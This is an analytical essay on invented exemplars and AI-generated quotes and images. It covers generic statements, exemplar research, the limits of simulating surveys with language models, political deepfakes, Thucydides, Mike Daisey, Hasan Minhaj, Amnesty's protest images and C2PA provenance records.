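Another group of theories puts the comparative reading at the centre. Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz, in *Generics and Alternatives*, propose that how acceptable it is to say "Gs are f" depends on the share of Gs with the property minus the share of the relevant alternatives with it:

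P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

The result is 1 if every G has the property and nothing else does, and 0 if the property is equally common everywhere. Right-handed Canadians score about 0, which explains why the sentence about them sounds odd. The landlords score 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, barely above the Canadians. A fuller version of the formula divides the difference by the share of outsiders who lack the property, which gives 0.08 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.083, and then multiplies by a number for the property's emotional impact. If contempt counted three times as much as a neutral attitude, the landlords' score would rise to 0.25, even though the share of contemptuous landlords would be the same.

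Hermans and colleagues compared several of these theories. They showed 175 Belgian psychology students tables of how many members of two alien groups had some feature, then asked them to rate a generic about one group from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable). The average rating was 1.40 when the feature was common in that group, −0.16 when about half had it and −1.31 when it was rare. Whether the feature was more or less common in the other group moved the average only between −0.15 and 0.11. Whether the feature was dangerous affected ratings only when about half the group had it.

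People who are shown the figures seem to judge a generic mostly by something close to the majority reading. If that carries over to landlords, few people would accept a generic based on a figure of 12%, and learning that the figure for outsiders is 4% would hardly help. The experiment is biased towards this result, because the two groups never differed by more than 20 percentage points, which left less room for the comparison to matter. The students also saw every combination in turn, which may have led them to focus on the numbers. A leaflet with Martin's quote, unlike the experiment, gives readers no numbers.

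### What people infer from one vivid case

A quote adds a person to a generic statement. Communication researchers call such a person an *exemplar*, a single case from which an audience judges a whole group. Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius brought the research together in *Exemplification in Communication* (2000). In a typical experiment, participants read a news report that gives the share of people who hold some view and quotes a few individuals. The researchers vary the mix of individuals quoted but keep the stated share the same.

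In experiments that Brosius and Anke Bathelt published in 1994, readers' estimates of public opinion followed the mix of individuals in a report, even when its figures pointed the other way. The usual explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, and a sharp-tongued man with eleven flats is easier to recall than a percentage.

A 1980 experiment tested something very close to the food-stamp videos. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave participants a magazine-style portrait of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some participants that her long stay was typical, and others that most recipients left welfare much sooner. Both groups had a harsher opinion of welfare recipients than people who had not read the portrait, and being told she was unusual made little difference.

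This research has limits. Many early participants were students who read about issues they had no strong views on and answered within minutes. Exemplars also tend to shift people's estimates of what others think more than they shift people's own opinions. A tenant with twenty years' experience of landlords has many examples of her own, so Martin would probably change her mind very little. He should have more influence on someone who has never rented.

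Research on political opponents shows how wrong a picture of a group can become. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported in 2018 that Americans on average believed 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. They also believed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. The non-profit More in Common called a similar error about beliefs the "perception gap". In its 2019 report, Democrats and Republicans estimated that about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, but the real share was about 30%.

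Later work suggests that prejudice explains only part of these errors. People overestimate small percentages of almost every kind. In a 2022 YouGov poll, Americans estimated on average that 30% of the population lives in New York City, about ten times the true figure, and nobody has a partisan reason to believe that. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argue that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their guess towards the middle of the scale. If so, respondents would also overestimate a hypothetical 12% share of contemptuous landlords before reading any quotes. More in Common's result also depends on which opinions it classed as extreme.

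Survey answers also depend on whom people have in mind. James Druckman and colleagues found in 2022 that when a survey asks Americans about members of the other party, they tend to picture someone ideological who often talks about politics. They feel less hostile when the question describes a moderate who rarely does. The respondents were therefore judging an unusually vocal opponent whom they took to be typical. This doesn't prove that vivid examples create the gap, but it suggests that many readers of a quote about "what they really think" already have someone like Martin in mind.

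### Checking a depicted group against the figures

Official figures can test some general claims. The food-stamp videos are a good case because the US Department of Agriculture publishes data on who receives food stamps. *Who gets food stamps?* (Tuquero, 2025) gives the department's figures for 2023 as follows.

| Race or ethnicity | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| White | 35.4% |
| African American | 25.7% |
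| Hispanic | 15.6% |
| Asian | 3.9% |
| Native American | 1.3% |
| Multiracial | 1% |
| Unknown | 17% |

Most of the invented recipients in the videos were Black women. The general claim that food-stamp recipients are Black is false on the majority reading. The table lists 25.7% of recipients as Black and 17% as of unknown race, so even if everyone in the second group were Black, the total would be only 42.7%. No group has a majority, and the largest is White. The claim is true on the comparative reading, because Black people make up only 13 or 14% of Americans and so are over-represented among recipients. But this supports only the race of the invented women, because the table has no data on stealing, shouting at cashiers or selling benefits for cash, which is what they were doing in the videos.

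Tuquero was checking a chart that made a related mistake with real numbers. One post of the chart drew 3.1 million views on X in the last week of October 2025. The chart, titled "Food Stamps by Ethnicity", listed 45.6% for Afghans, 42.4% for Somalis and 8.6% for White people, and many who shared it concluded that most recipients were foreigners. The percentages were close to those in a census survey, but they were the share of each group's households that received food stamps, not each group's share of all recipient households.

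An invented city with 1,000 Afghan households and 100,000 White ones illustrates the difference. At the chart's rates, 456 Afghan households and 8,600 White households would receive food stamps, so White recipients would outnumber Afghan ones by almost nineteen to one. Nationally, 89.4% of recipients were citizens born in the United States, 6.2% were naturalised citizens, 1.1% were refugees and 3.3% were other non-citizens.

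Most groups have no comparable table. Governments count benefit recipients, but they rarely measure how many people despise another group. For the landlord request, somebody would have to run a survey, which raises the question of whether a language model could replace that survey.

### Asking a model instead of asking people

Researchers have tried this since about 2022, calling it survey simulation or "silicon sampling". To simulate the landlord survey, a researcher first collects a few hundred profiles of landlords, giving age, sex, region, income and perhaps political party. She puts each profile into a prompt with the survey question and its possible answers, and instructs the model to answer as that person. The model either picks one answer or gives a probability for each. She then weights the results to match the real population and, if a real survey exists, compares the results with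 it.

Simulated people are attractive because they cost less to survey. They always answer, while only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and messages, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues got promising early results when they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, short backstories of real participants in American election surveys. The model's answers reproduced many of the overall patterns in the real ones. James Bisbee and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2024. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), their simulated answers came close to the survey averages but varied too little from person to person. The links between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed from those in the real survey, and some ran in the opposite direction.

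In 2023, Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a way to measure caricature in text that a model writes as a simulated person. They asked whether the text could be told apart from the model's ordinary text on the same topic, and then whether the difference was mainly the vocabulary of the group label. For example, a model writing as a landlord about the weather produces a caricature if it keeps mentioning rent. With GPT-4, the strongest public model that year, caricature was worst for political and marginalised groups and for general topics.

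In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models *misportrayed* groups. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine about the group than to what members say about themselves. The models also *flattened* groups, because their answers varied less than those of real members. The researchers trace both problems to training. Text on the internet is rarely labeled with who wrote it, so a model learns what people write about a group together with what its members write. Training also rewards the most likely answer rather than the full range of answers.

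An invented quote can contain both of these errors. A user who asks for "what landlords really think" may get what tenants say about landlords, rewritten in the first person. If the user asks for another quote, the second speaker may be much like the first.

### What the 2026 studies found

Newer models have not solved the problem, though the studies differ on what form it takes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models a US survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. When the models were asked for a probability for each answer, the overall spread of US opinion was close to the real one. But the models' answers depended far more on identity than real people's answers do. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' real answers on gender roles and 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence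 in banks, the real figure is about 1.5%, while the models' figure was as high as 67%.

A market researcher or campaigner who relied on these simulations would make bad decisions. Chen and colleagues calculated that the models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and in at least half of cases misidentified the group most likely to hold a view. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

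Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found nearly the reverse. They tested eleven publicly downloadable models and three commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model received a real person's demographic record and eight of their earlier answers, then predicted further answers. In the middle-ranking downloadable model, the predicted differences between groups were typically about a fifth of their real size. The models missed 55% of the differences that the human data clearly supported, and about one in nine of the differences they did produce pointed the wrong way.

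The models' errors were concentrated in opinions. The middle-ranking model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. In one survey, Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement. Seven of the eleven models wrongly made atheists more likely to say this. A plain statistical model with the same information about each person, fitted to other people's real answers, reproduced 77% of the attitude differences, so that information can be used to predict attitudes.

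In the invented landlord survey, the real gap is 8 points. If it were shrunk to a fifth, as in one result, it would be 1.6 points, and a researcher would conclude that landlords think like everyone else. If it were multiplied by two to four, as in the other, it would be 16 to 32 points.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team asked its questions. Wang and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigned to every answer, and they note that drawing a single answer per person can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. If 60% of a group lean one way and the model always gives the more likely answer, all of its simulated members will agree. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen's team also found exaggeration when it asked for probabilities. The teams also used different models and questions, and only one of them supplied people's earlier answers. They disagree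 about overall opinion too. The downloadable models in the later study missed the real distribution by 22 to 51 percentage points before receiving any demographic record. Users therefore have no standard correction to apply, since nobody could say in advance whether to increase or reduce the model's differences.

An invented quote resembles the most extreme form of the single-answer method. It gives one answer from one respondent, and the wording of the request makes a memorable answer more likely.

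In another experiment in the same study, Wang and colleagues kept each person's earlier answers but replaced their demographic record with a random stranger's. In reality, people earning $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With the swapped records, the gap among the simulated people was 51 points when they were grouped by the income written in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. The model therefore answered largely from the demographic label, which is all a user supplies when asking for a landlord's opinion.

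*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even weaker connection. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity shifted the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real opinion. Attributes involving race were the least reliable throughout.

More information about real people helps in some circumstances. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that a study of digital twins, models that imitate particular people, reached 85% relative accuracy with over 1,000 people who had given long interviews. Kinzinger (2026) built twins from large numbers of past survey answers, and the best version predicted 78.8% of the answers it had not seen. Adding detail to a profile helps less. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee and Perelli, 2026) found that detailed personas from unrelated sources rarely beat basic demographics,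 mostly because they described the wrong population, while accurate matching to the target group improved the results substantially. All of these methods start with data from real respondents, which the person asking for a landlord quote has not provided.

Some pollsters are cautious for similar reasons. According to a 2026 interview published by Pew Research Center, studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Pew says it surveys only real people. Gallup, however, has begun researching whether simulated respondents could work for its business, and Verasight reports that other polling companies have launched similar projects. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* describes how Axios has already reported simulated findings as though they came from a poll of real people.

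### One picture has to choose

Images are harder to get right than text because a realistic picture of a person must show a skin colour, an age and a sex, whereas a writer can use "some" or "about one in eight". In 2023 the *Washington Post* asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for photographs of a person receiving social services. The generator produced only non-White people, most of them with dark skin, although White people are the largest group on food stamps.

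Correcting for stereotypes can cause the opposite error. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to make pictures of people after it produced, among other things, Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Both systems are old now, but better technology cannot remove the difficulty. A generator that matched the official figures perfectly would show a Black person in about a quarter of its pictures of food-stamp recipients. Only someone who looked at a few dozen of those pictures could see that they were accurate as a group, and a viewer on social media usually sees one.

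### What a model could offer instead

The most direct substitute for an invented quote is a real one. A model with web search could look for landlords who have spoken about tenants on the record and give the user their words with the source. A real quote would still be little evidence about landlords in general, because it shows only that at least one landlord talks this way. A user who picks the nastiest of thirty quotes will mislead readers about landlords almost as much as Martin does.

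For a claim about landlords in general, the model needs a survey. It could say, "In a 2025 survey of 500 landlords, 60 agreed that tenants were just a source of income, and 440 did not" (an invented example). The past tense and the numbers help limit the claim to what the survey found. *Generics in science communication* reports that readers took generic statements of scientific findings to apply more widely than past-tense statements, but found the past-tense versions more credible. A precise sentence may therefore sound less weak than a campaigner fears.

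A figure influences readers more when it appears without quotes. The Belgian students, who saw only tables, judged generics largely by the numbers, whereas Brosius and Bathelt's readers, who saw numbers next to quoted people, relied mostly on the quotes. If a user puts "12%" in small print under a contemptuous quote, readers will probably remember the contempt better than the figure.

A model could also write several contrasting voices and say clearly that it invented them. This suits a training exercise or a classroom discussion, where people want to hear how different landlords might talk. But if one of three invented landlords is contemptuous, readers may infer that a third of real landlords are. To match the invented survey, about one voice in eight should sound like Martin, but setting that proportion for a real group requires real data. Models also tend to make the members of a group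 too similar, so the other seven voices need checking in case they all sound like the same polite landlord.

Often there is no good survey. The model can then report that it found none and offer a sentence that the available evidence supports. That sentence begins "One landlord told me" if the user has one real source, or "Some landlords" if he has several.

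## The argument that a true message excuses an invented example

Suppose a good survey of landlords did exist, and 80% agreed that tenants were just a source of income. (All the landlord figures here are invented.) Martin would still be made up, but whoever put his quote in a leaflet could now tell critics that the message was right. Why should it matter that no Martin ever said it?

People who make the emblematic defence usually do so in a sentence, as Kremer and dela Rosa did. Written out to give it the best chance, the argument is:

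1. The general claim is true.
2. The invention conveys the general claim better than the available facts do.
3. The false particular claim misleads nobody about anything important.
4. Therefore it is permissible to make the invention and publish it.

The defender needs all three premises. If the general claim is false, he has used one falsehood to spread another. If the facts would have made the point as well, he had no reason to invent anything. And if the false particular claim misleads people about something important, he has to argue that deceiving them was worth it, which is much harder to defend.

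### An illustration that looks like evidence

People who invent examples to illustrate a general claim have rarely shown that the claim is true, and the invention cannot help them show it. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks that either 12% or 60% of landlords share Martin's contempt, and that the two figures are equally likely. If she believes that a reporter picked Martin at random, her confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50% to 83%, because a random landlord is five times as likely to be contemptuous if that figure is correct (0.60 ÷ 0.12 = 5).

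But a chatbot asked for a contemptuous landlord will write one in either case, so the ratio is 1 and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. The whole increase comes from her false belief about the quote's origin. If the true figure is 60%, she has moved closer to it by luck.

The defender can reply that he never offered Martin as evidence. The survey is the evidence, and Martin only puts its figure into a person's words. Textbooks are full of made-up shoppers and commuters, and nobody calls them lies. This is a good reply when the survey is printed beside the quote and the reader can tell that Martin is an illustration. If the leaflet gives his age and his eleven flats but no survey, the reader will probably treat him as evidence, whatever the maker intended.

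### Why the facts were not enough

The research on exemplars found that readers remember one sharp-tongued man better than a percentage, but that man can be a real person. The more common an attitude is, the less anyone needs to invent an example of it. If 80% of landlords think as Martin does, a reporter who rings two at random has a 96% chance of reaching at least one who does. If only 12% do, her chance is 23%.

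However, something can be common and still hard to record. Landlords may be polite to reporters, prisoners may be afraid to talk, and a lot of cruelty happens where nobody has a camera. Someone defending an invented example has a serious case if they can point to an obstacle like these, but wanting a stronger quote than real landlords supply doesn't count as one.

He also has to explain why the invented quote should look real. The leaflet could instead say, "Imagine a landlord who thinks of his tenants as direct debits," which keeps the idea and much of the vividness. If the realistic quote persuades more people, that is probably partly because some readers believe Martin exists. That belief may not explain the whole difference, since films move audiences who know the actors are acting.

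### What counts as important

An error matters if people would think or act differently without it. By that test, the error in the fake picture of Maduro in custody doesn't matter, but someone who learns that Martin is fake loses what she took for evidence. The details of an invented example, even those its maker may think of as decoration, can also mislead people about how often something happens, how recently it happened or who knew about it.

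One rough check is whether the maker would mind telling the audience that the example is invented. If its truth really doesn't matter, he should have little reason to mind. If he is reluctant to tell people who don't know, he has some reason to think that their belief matters. He might object that an admission can spoil an effect even when nobody is being deceived, as it would if an actor playing Hamlet kept stopping to say that he wasn't Danish, but Hamlet's audience already knows that.

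### Costs to people outside the exchange

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the invention may hurt other people. With the 80% figure, one landlord in five does not share Martin's view but may be assumed to be like him. The defender can rightly reply that an honest report of the survey would do the same to that landlord, but Martin goes further than the survey. He says that tenants are a source of income and that he would replace anyone who complained, and a landlord who agrees with the first statement has not agreed with the second.

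An invented example can also harm a tenant who has a genuine letter from a contemptuous landlord, because readers who have just learned that Martin was fake may suspect her letter too. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) quotes Nate Persily of Stanford, who thinks the main harm of AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake. This is an expert's judgement, and it would be hard to count the true complaints dismissed for this reason.

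One more fake among millions probably makes no difference to trust in general, as the defender could argue. But a fake about landlords, once exposed, would probably cast the most doubt on true complaints about landlords, and so hurt the people he wanted to help.

### The same method in an opponent's hands

Another check, the *symmetry test*, is whether the defender would accept the same method from his opponents. If he objects to a landlords' association quoting an invented tenant, he has to explain how that tenant differs from Martin.

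His general claim is true and theirs is false, which matters because the argument never excused inventions that spread a false message. But the association is just as sure of its claim. People can act only on what they believe, so permission to invent examples for true claims becomes, in practice, permission to invent them for any claim they are sure of. The most certain people will use it most. Readers cannot apply the rule, because they would need to know which claims were true before deciding which quotes to trust.

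He might instead accept the method whoever uses it. In the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign published an AI video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Cornyn's campaign answered with an artificial Paxton driving two women captioned as his mistresses, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Neither side could easily complain about the other's method, but two campaigns can consistently accept a practice that leaves voters worse informed and that voters never agreed to.

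### Thucydides and the composite

Thucydides, an Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, filled his account of the war between Athens and Sparta with speeches. *Thucydides 1.22* (Lehmann, 2015) gives three translations of the passage in which Thucydides explains how he wrote them. He had heard some of the speeches himself and got others from informants, and nobody could remember the exact words. So he made the speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while staying as close as he could to "the general sense of what they really said" (Richard Crawley's 1866 translation).

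He had a good reason to go beyond the available facts, because nobody had a recording. It is harder to say whether he misled anyone about anything important. His two rules conflict whenever a speaker failed to say what the occasion called for, and even a reader who knows both cannot tell which one he followed in a given sentence.

Donald Kagan's *The speeches in Thucydides and the Mytilene debate*, first published in 1975, describes the question of how accurately Thucydides reports speeches as one of the longest-running arguments about him, and one that has produced little agreement. Viggiano (2026), in *Unreported Speeches in Thucydides 2.55-65*, follows Kagan in holding that the speeches contain the real arguments, if not the exact words. Schütrumpf, in *As I thought that the speakers most likely might have spoken*, thinks Thucydides inferred from the circumstances what each speaker had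 probably said, much as orators of his time argued from probability.

On Schütrumpf's reading, each speech in Thucydides is a historian's estimate. A chatbot that writes what a landlord "would probably say" also estimates, but from much less evidence, because Thucydides had a real speaker, a real decision and often a witness.

Journalists have defended composite characters in a similar way. In the 1940s Joseph Mitchell wrote *New Yorker* profiles of Mr Flood, a 93-year-old who lived near New York's fish market, and presented him as one man. When the profiles came out as a book in 1948, Mitchell told readers that Flood combined several old men, and that he had wanted the stories to be "truthful rather than factual".

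Combining sources can mislead even if every detail is accurate. Suppose five unpleasant habits are each found in one landlord in five, and having one doesn't make a landlord more likely to have another. Only one landlord in 3,125 would have all five, but a composite landlord could easily have them all. Such habits probably go together to some extent, so the true figure would be higher, but the composite would still be worse than nearly all the landlords he represents.

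### Mike Daisey and Apple's suppliers

In 2010 the American monologuist Mike Daisey began performing a show about his visit to the Chinese factories that make Apple's products. The radio programme This American Life broadcast part of it in January 2012, and the episode became its most downloaded. The programme withdrew the story two months later. Its *Retraction* (2012) includes interviews with Daisey and his interpreter, Cathy Lee, whom the reporter Rob Schmitz had found through a web search.

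The programme's staff still believed what Daisey had said about Apple and its supplier Foxconn, because other journalists, advocacy groups and Apple's own audits had confirmed much of it, but they no longer believed his account of his trip. In it, he described armed guards at Foxconn's gates, workers as young as 12, and people whose hands shook because the solvent n-hexane had poisoned them. He also described a man who had lost the use of his hand making iPads, and who stroked the screen of Daisey's iPad and called it magic. Lee remembered no guns, child workers or poisoned workers. She remembered the man, but said he had never mentioned working at Foxconn.

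Daisey admitted that he had not met the poisoned workers. They were real, but they were in Suzhou, nearly a thousand miles from the meeting he described. He said he had wanted to capture "the totality of my trip". He insisted that he had met the man and a 13-year-old girl.

If Lee was right about the children, Daisey's account of them shows how an invented detail can distort a true general claim. Apple's audits did find underage workers, 91 in 2010 among hundreds of thousands, or fewer than one in 2,000. Daisey told the programme's host, Ira Glass, that he had spoken to more than 100 people and that five or six were underage, which is about one in twenty. In the show he met them within two hours and used this to accuse Apple of looking away, asking, "Do you really think Apple doesn't know?" The audits may well have missed many children, but his account made child labour look about a hundred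 times as common as the audit figures did.

Daisey embellished because the press had lost interest in Foxconn's workers and he wanted people to care. But real events could have made people care. Charles Duhigg of the *New York Times* told Glass about two explosions in 2011 at factories making iPads, which killed four people and injured 77. Both came from aluminium dust, a known hazard that ventilation can control. Daisey also kept performing the show after the retraction. Poynter's *Mike Daisey cuts questionable parts from Apple monologue* reports that he removed the doubtful scenes and added a prologue about the controversy, so the show evidently did not depend on those scenes.

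But at the time, he had thought it did. When the programme's staff asked for his interpreter's details, he gave them a false name and said her number no longer worked. He later told Glass he had been terrified that the work would "come apart" if he untied these things. That fear is hard to reconcile with the idea that the false details did not matter.

The stage version is more open to argument. Daisey regretted presenting the story as journalism but defended it as theatre, where he thought audiences understood truth differently. Glass had seen the show in a theatre and believed every word. He thought people assume a man on stage is telling the truth when he says something happened to him, and he asked for "honest labeling". Lee thought a writer was allowed to exaggerate, but she would have preferred Americans to hear the truth about China.

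### Hasan Minhaj's emotional truth

Comedy audiences expect exaggeration, and the comedian Hasan Minhaj relied on that. In September 2023 the *New Yorker* reported that he had invented parts of his stories about racism and threats against his family. In one story, a girl's mother turns him away at the door on prom night because relatives will be taking photographs. In another, white powder from an envelope falls on his baby daughter and hospital staff rush her away.

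On the Media's *The Hasan Minhaj Scandal and Evolving Expectations of Truth in Comedy* includes parts of his reply. He said the mother really had refused him, but a few days before the prom. He had opened an envelope of powder with his daughter nearby, but she was not taken to hospital. He said his wife kept asking that night what would have happened if the powder had fallen on the girl, and he invented the hospital scene to make audiences feel the same fear.

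The comedian Hasan Minhaj told a magazine that "the emotional truth is first", according to TheWrap's *Hasan Minhaj Admits He Embellished Stories of Racial Discrimination in His Act*. TVLine's *Hasan Minhaj Defends Embellished Details In Stand-Up Specials* quotes his claim that "the punch line is worth the fictionalized premise" and the interviewer's answer, "But it didn't happen to you."

If Minhaj's account is right, he started from events that happened to him, but both changes exaggerate the injury. The doorstep scene also makes a real woman seem crueller than she was, because in the show she lets him come to the house before refusing him.

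Whether he misled people about anything important depends on what they thought they were hearing. Minhaj said he had assumed that audiences expected facts to come first in his political programme, *Patriot Act*, and expected a blurrier line between fact and fiction in his stand-up. Jesse David Fox, a comedy critic, told On the Media that there was something to think about if learning the facts would "completely delegitimize the story". He agreed that "broken contract" was the right phrase, but he also hoped that audiences would stop worrying about accuracy at comedy shows.

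WBEZ's *The voice of Hasan Minhaj is still vital and not worth canceling* defends the comedian and blames people who used the affair to tell Muslim Americans that "their stories are untrue". The essay is right to blame them, but Minhaj's inventions gave them the opportunity to disbelieve people who had invented nothing.

### Real words from an artificial politician

In October 2025, during the third week of the federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a 30-second ad about Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In it, an AI-generated Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer had said this to the site Punchbowl News, which published his words only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) gives the rest of the quote, in which he explained that Democrats had expected a fight over health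 care and prepared for it. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, answered critics by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," and the committee described the ad as "visualizing" them.

The committee had a point. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *GOP turns Schumer print quotes into AI-generated video of him saying shutdown* (2025) summarises the interview as suggesting that a longer shutdown would help Democrats politically. The shortened quote would have been just as incomplete in print. AI added the grin and the repetition, which make a remark about tactics look like gloating. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have laid the quote over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. That would have conveyed his words without inventing a performance.

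On 11 March 2026 the committee released an 85-second deepfake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old posts on X. *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes some of the posts, including one that called "radicalized white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, confirmed that the posts were real but the footage was fabricated.

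The artificial Talarico also comments on the posts. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico had ever said "oh, this one is so touching" or "oh, I love this one too". Reuters noted that the artificial one adds "So true. So true." in the passage about white men. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that these were Talarico's real words and that "all we have done is visualize them", but had no comment on the additions.

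The sponsors' defence therefore covers the posts but not the invented comments. Most of the posts were about five years old, so a voter might reasonably wonder whether Talarico still stood by them. The invented comments give her an answer, and she has no way to tell that they came from the sponsors.

The committee may even be right. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, by a strategist who has worked for a Democratic candidate, says that Republicans circulated a clip of Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, and that he reposted it with the words "I approve this message". The committee could fairly have quoted a real endorsement like that. Its general claim that he was the most radical Democrat Texans had ever seen is largely a matter of opinion, and voters inclined to agree could have judged it from the posts alone.

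A video with only the posts, read word for word and clearly marked, would be harder to judge. Farid told Dale that seeing a candidate read his posts aloud "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks campaigns are moving towards using such videos openly, as long as viewers are told what they are seeing. Telling viewers may not be enough, though, since the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted by Walker, says people can keep a bad feeling about a public figure from a video they recognised as synthetic.

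Other sponsors soon went further with Talarico's likeness. In June, Tuquero reports, a group called Citizens for Sanity had his likeness sing about "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. In September, Paxton's campaign had an artificial Talarico deliver partly reworded versions of his real remarks. A Texan who followed the race could have seen Talarico appear to speak his real words, altered words and words somebody else had written.

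On the symmetry test, Rodriguez seemed willing to accept the method from anyone. During the argument over the Schumer video she wrote, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." By contrast, a Republican opponent of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, published a fake video of him saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram, and Ossoff's campaign, when asked, committed to not using deepfakes that put false words in opponents' mouths.

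### Amnesty International's protest images

Amnesty International had a better reason for inventing pictures. In spring 2023 its Norwegian branch posted three AI-generated images to mark two years since Colombia's national strike, when police responded violently to protests over a tax increase and police brutality. In one image, officers drag away a woman draped in the national flag.

Amnesty explained in Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) that many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and that those who had not were still at risk. It wanted a "symbolic example" of that fear. It told Gizmodo that it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia, and that many of the abuses happened in darkness after the security forces cut the electricity. Each image had a note identifying it as an AI-produced illustration,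 and Amnesty said it had used vivid colours so that nobody would mistake the images for photographs.

The general claim was well supported, since Amnesty had published reports on police brutality during the protests. A viewer who missed the note and mistook the woman for a real protester would still have been right about what the police had done. The flag's stripes were in the wrong order, and Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI-generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash* (2023) adds that the police uniforms were out of date. Neither error would mislead anyone about the abuses, although critics could cite both.

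It is less clear that Amnesty needed these images. Vice pointed out that thousands of real photographs of the protests existed. Amnesty had also placed an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres among the generated images. She had lost an eye in the protests and found asylum in Norway, and she spoke under her own name. The need for anonymity justified leaving out the real faces of people who could not safely do that, but a drawing would have hidden their identities just as well as an image that resembled a photograph.

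Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights network WITNESS, objected to Amnesty's pictures because of their effect on other people with genuine footage. He told Gizmodo that his organisation had spent five years talking to hundreds of activists, journalists and others whose real images and videos were already being dismissed as fake, which forced them to "prove real". He feared that a large organisation's example would harm small local groups most. He did not cite a video that anyone had rejected because of Amnesty's pictures, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

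Amnesty soon removed the images from its social media posts, and *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* (Pontone, 2023) reports that it apologised. Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's director for the Americas, said it did not want criticism of the images to distract from its support for the victims. By then people were arguing about the images instead of the police, so the invented images probably conveyed the general claim less well than the photographs would have.

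Someone could still reasonably put the safety of a protester in Bogotá ahead of an uncertain risk to other people's credibility. Gregory expected that some uses of AI images in advocacy would be acceptable. But his objection to these images did not depend on anyone being fooled, so the note on each picture did not address it.

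## Whether labels and provenance records prevent the false impression

Amnesty's notes did not end the argument over its protest pictures, but many laws and company policies on AI-generated media rely on similar disclosures. The reasoning is that if everyone who sees Martin's quote also learns that a chatbot wrote it, nobody is deceived and the model can safely supply it.

A disclosure label is a notice to viewers that a picture is artificial. A *provenance record* is data attached to a file, or a watermark hidden inside it, that software can read to identify the tool that made the file. A platform can use the record to decide which posts to label. This process informs a viewer only if the record survives until the platform checks it, the platform labels the picture, and the viewer notices the label and believes it.

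### How a file records its origin

The main standard for attached data is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photograph of Martin outside his flats. A generator that follows the standard does the following:

1. It writes a few statements about the picture, for example that an AI model created it, and when.
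2. It runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string.
3. It packs the statements and the hash together and signs the package with a secret key that only the company holds. The signed package, called a manifest, goes into the file alongside the picture.

Anyone who later opens the file in a compatible program can check it. The program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and confirms the signature with the company's public certificate. If the user crops Martin's picture in a compatible editor, the editor adds a second manifest that refers to the first.

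The signature makes a manifest hard to forge, but anyone can remove one. A screenshot saves only the visible image to a new file, without the manifest. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their safeguards, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the manifest can also be lost when someone converts the file or when a platform re-encodes an upload to save space. A program that checks the new file finds no record, as it does with most old photographs.

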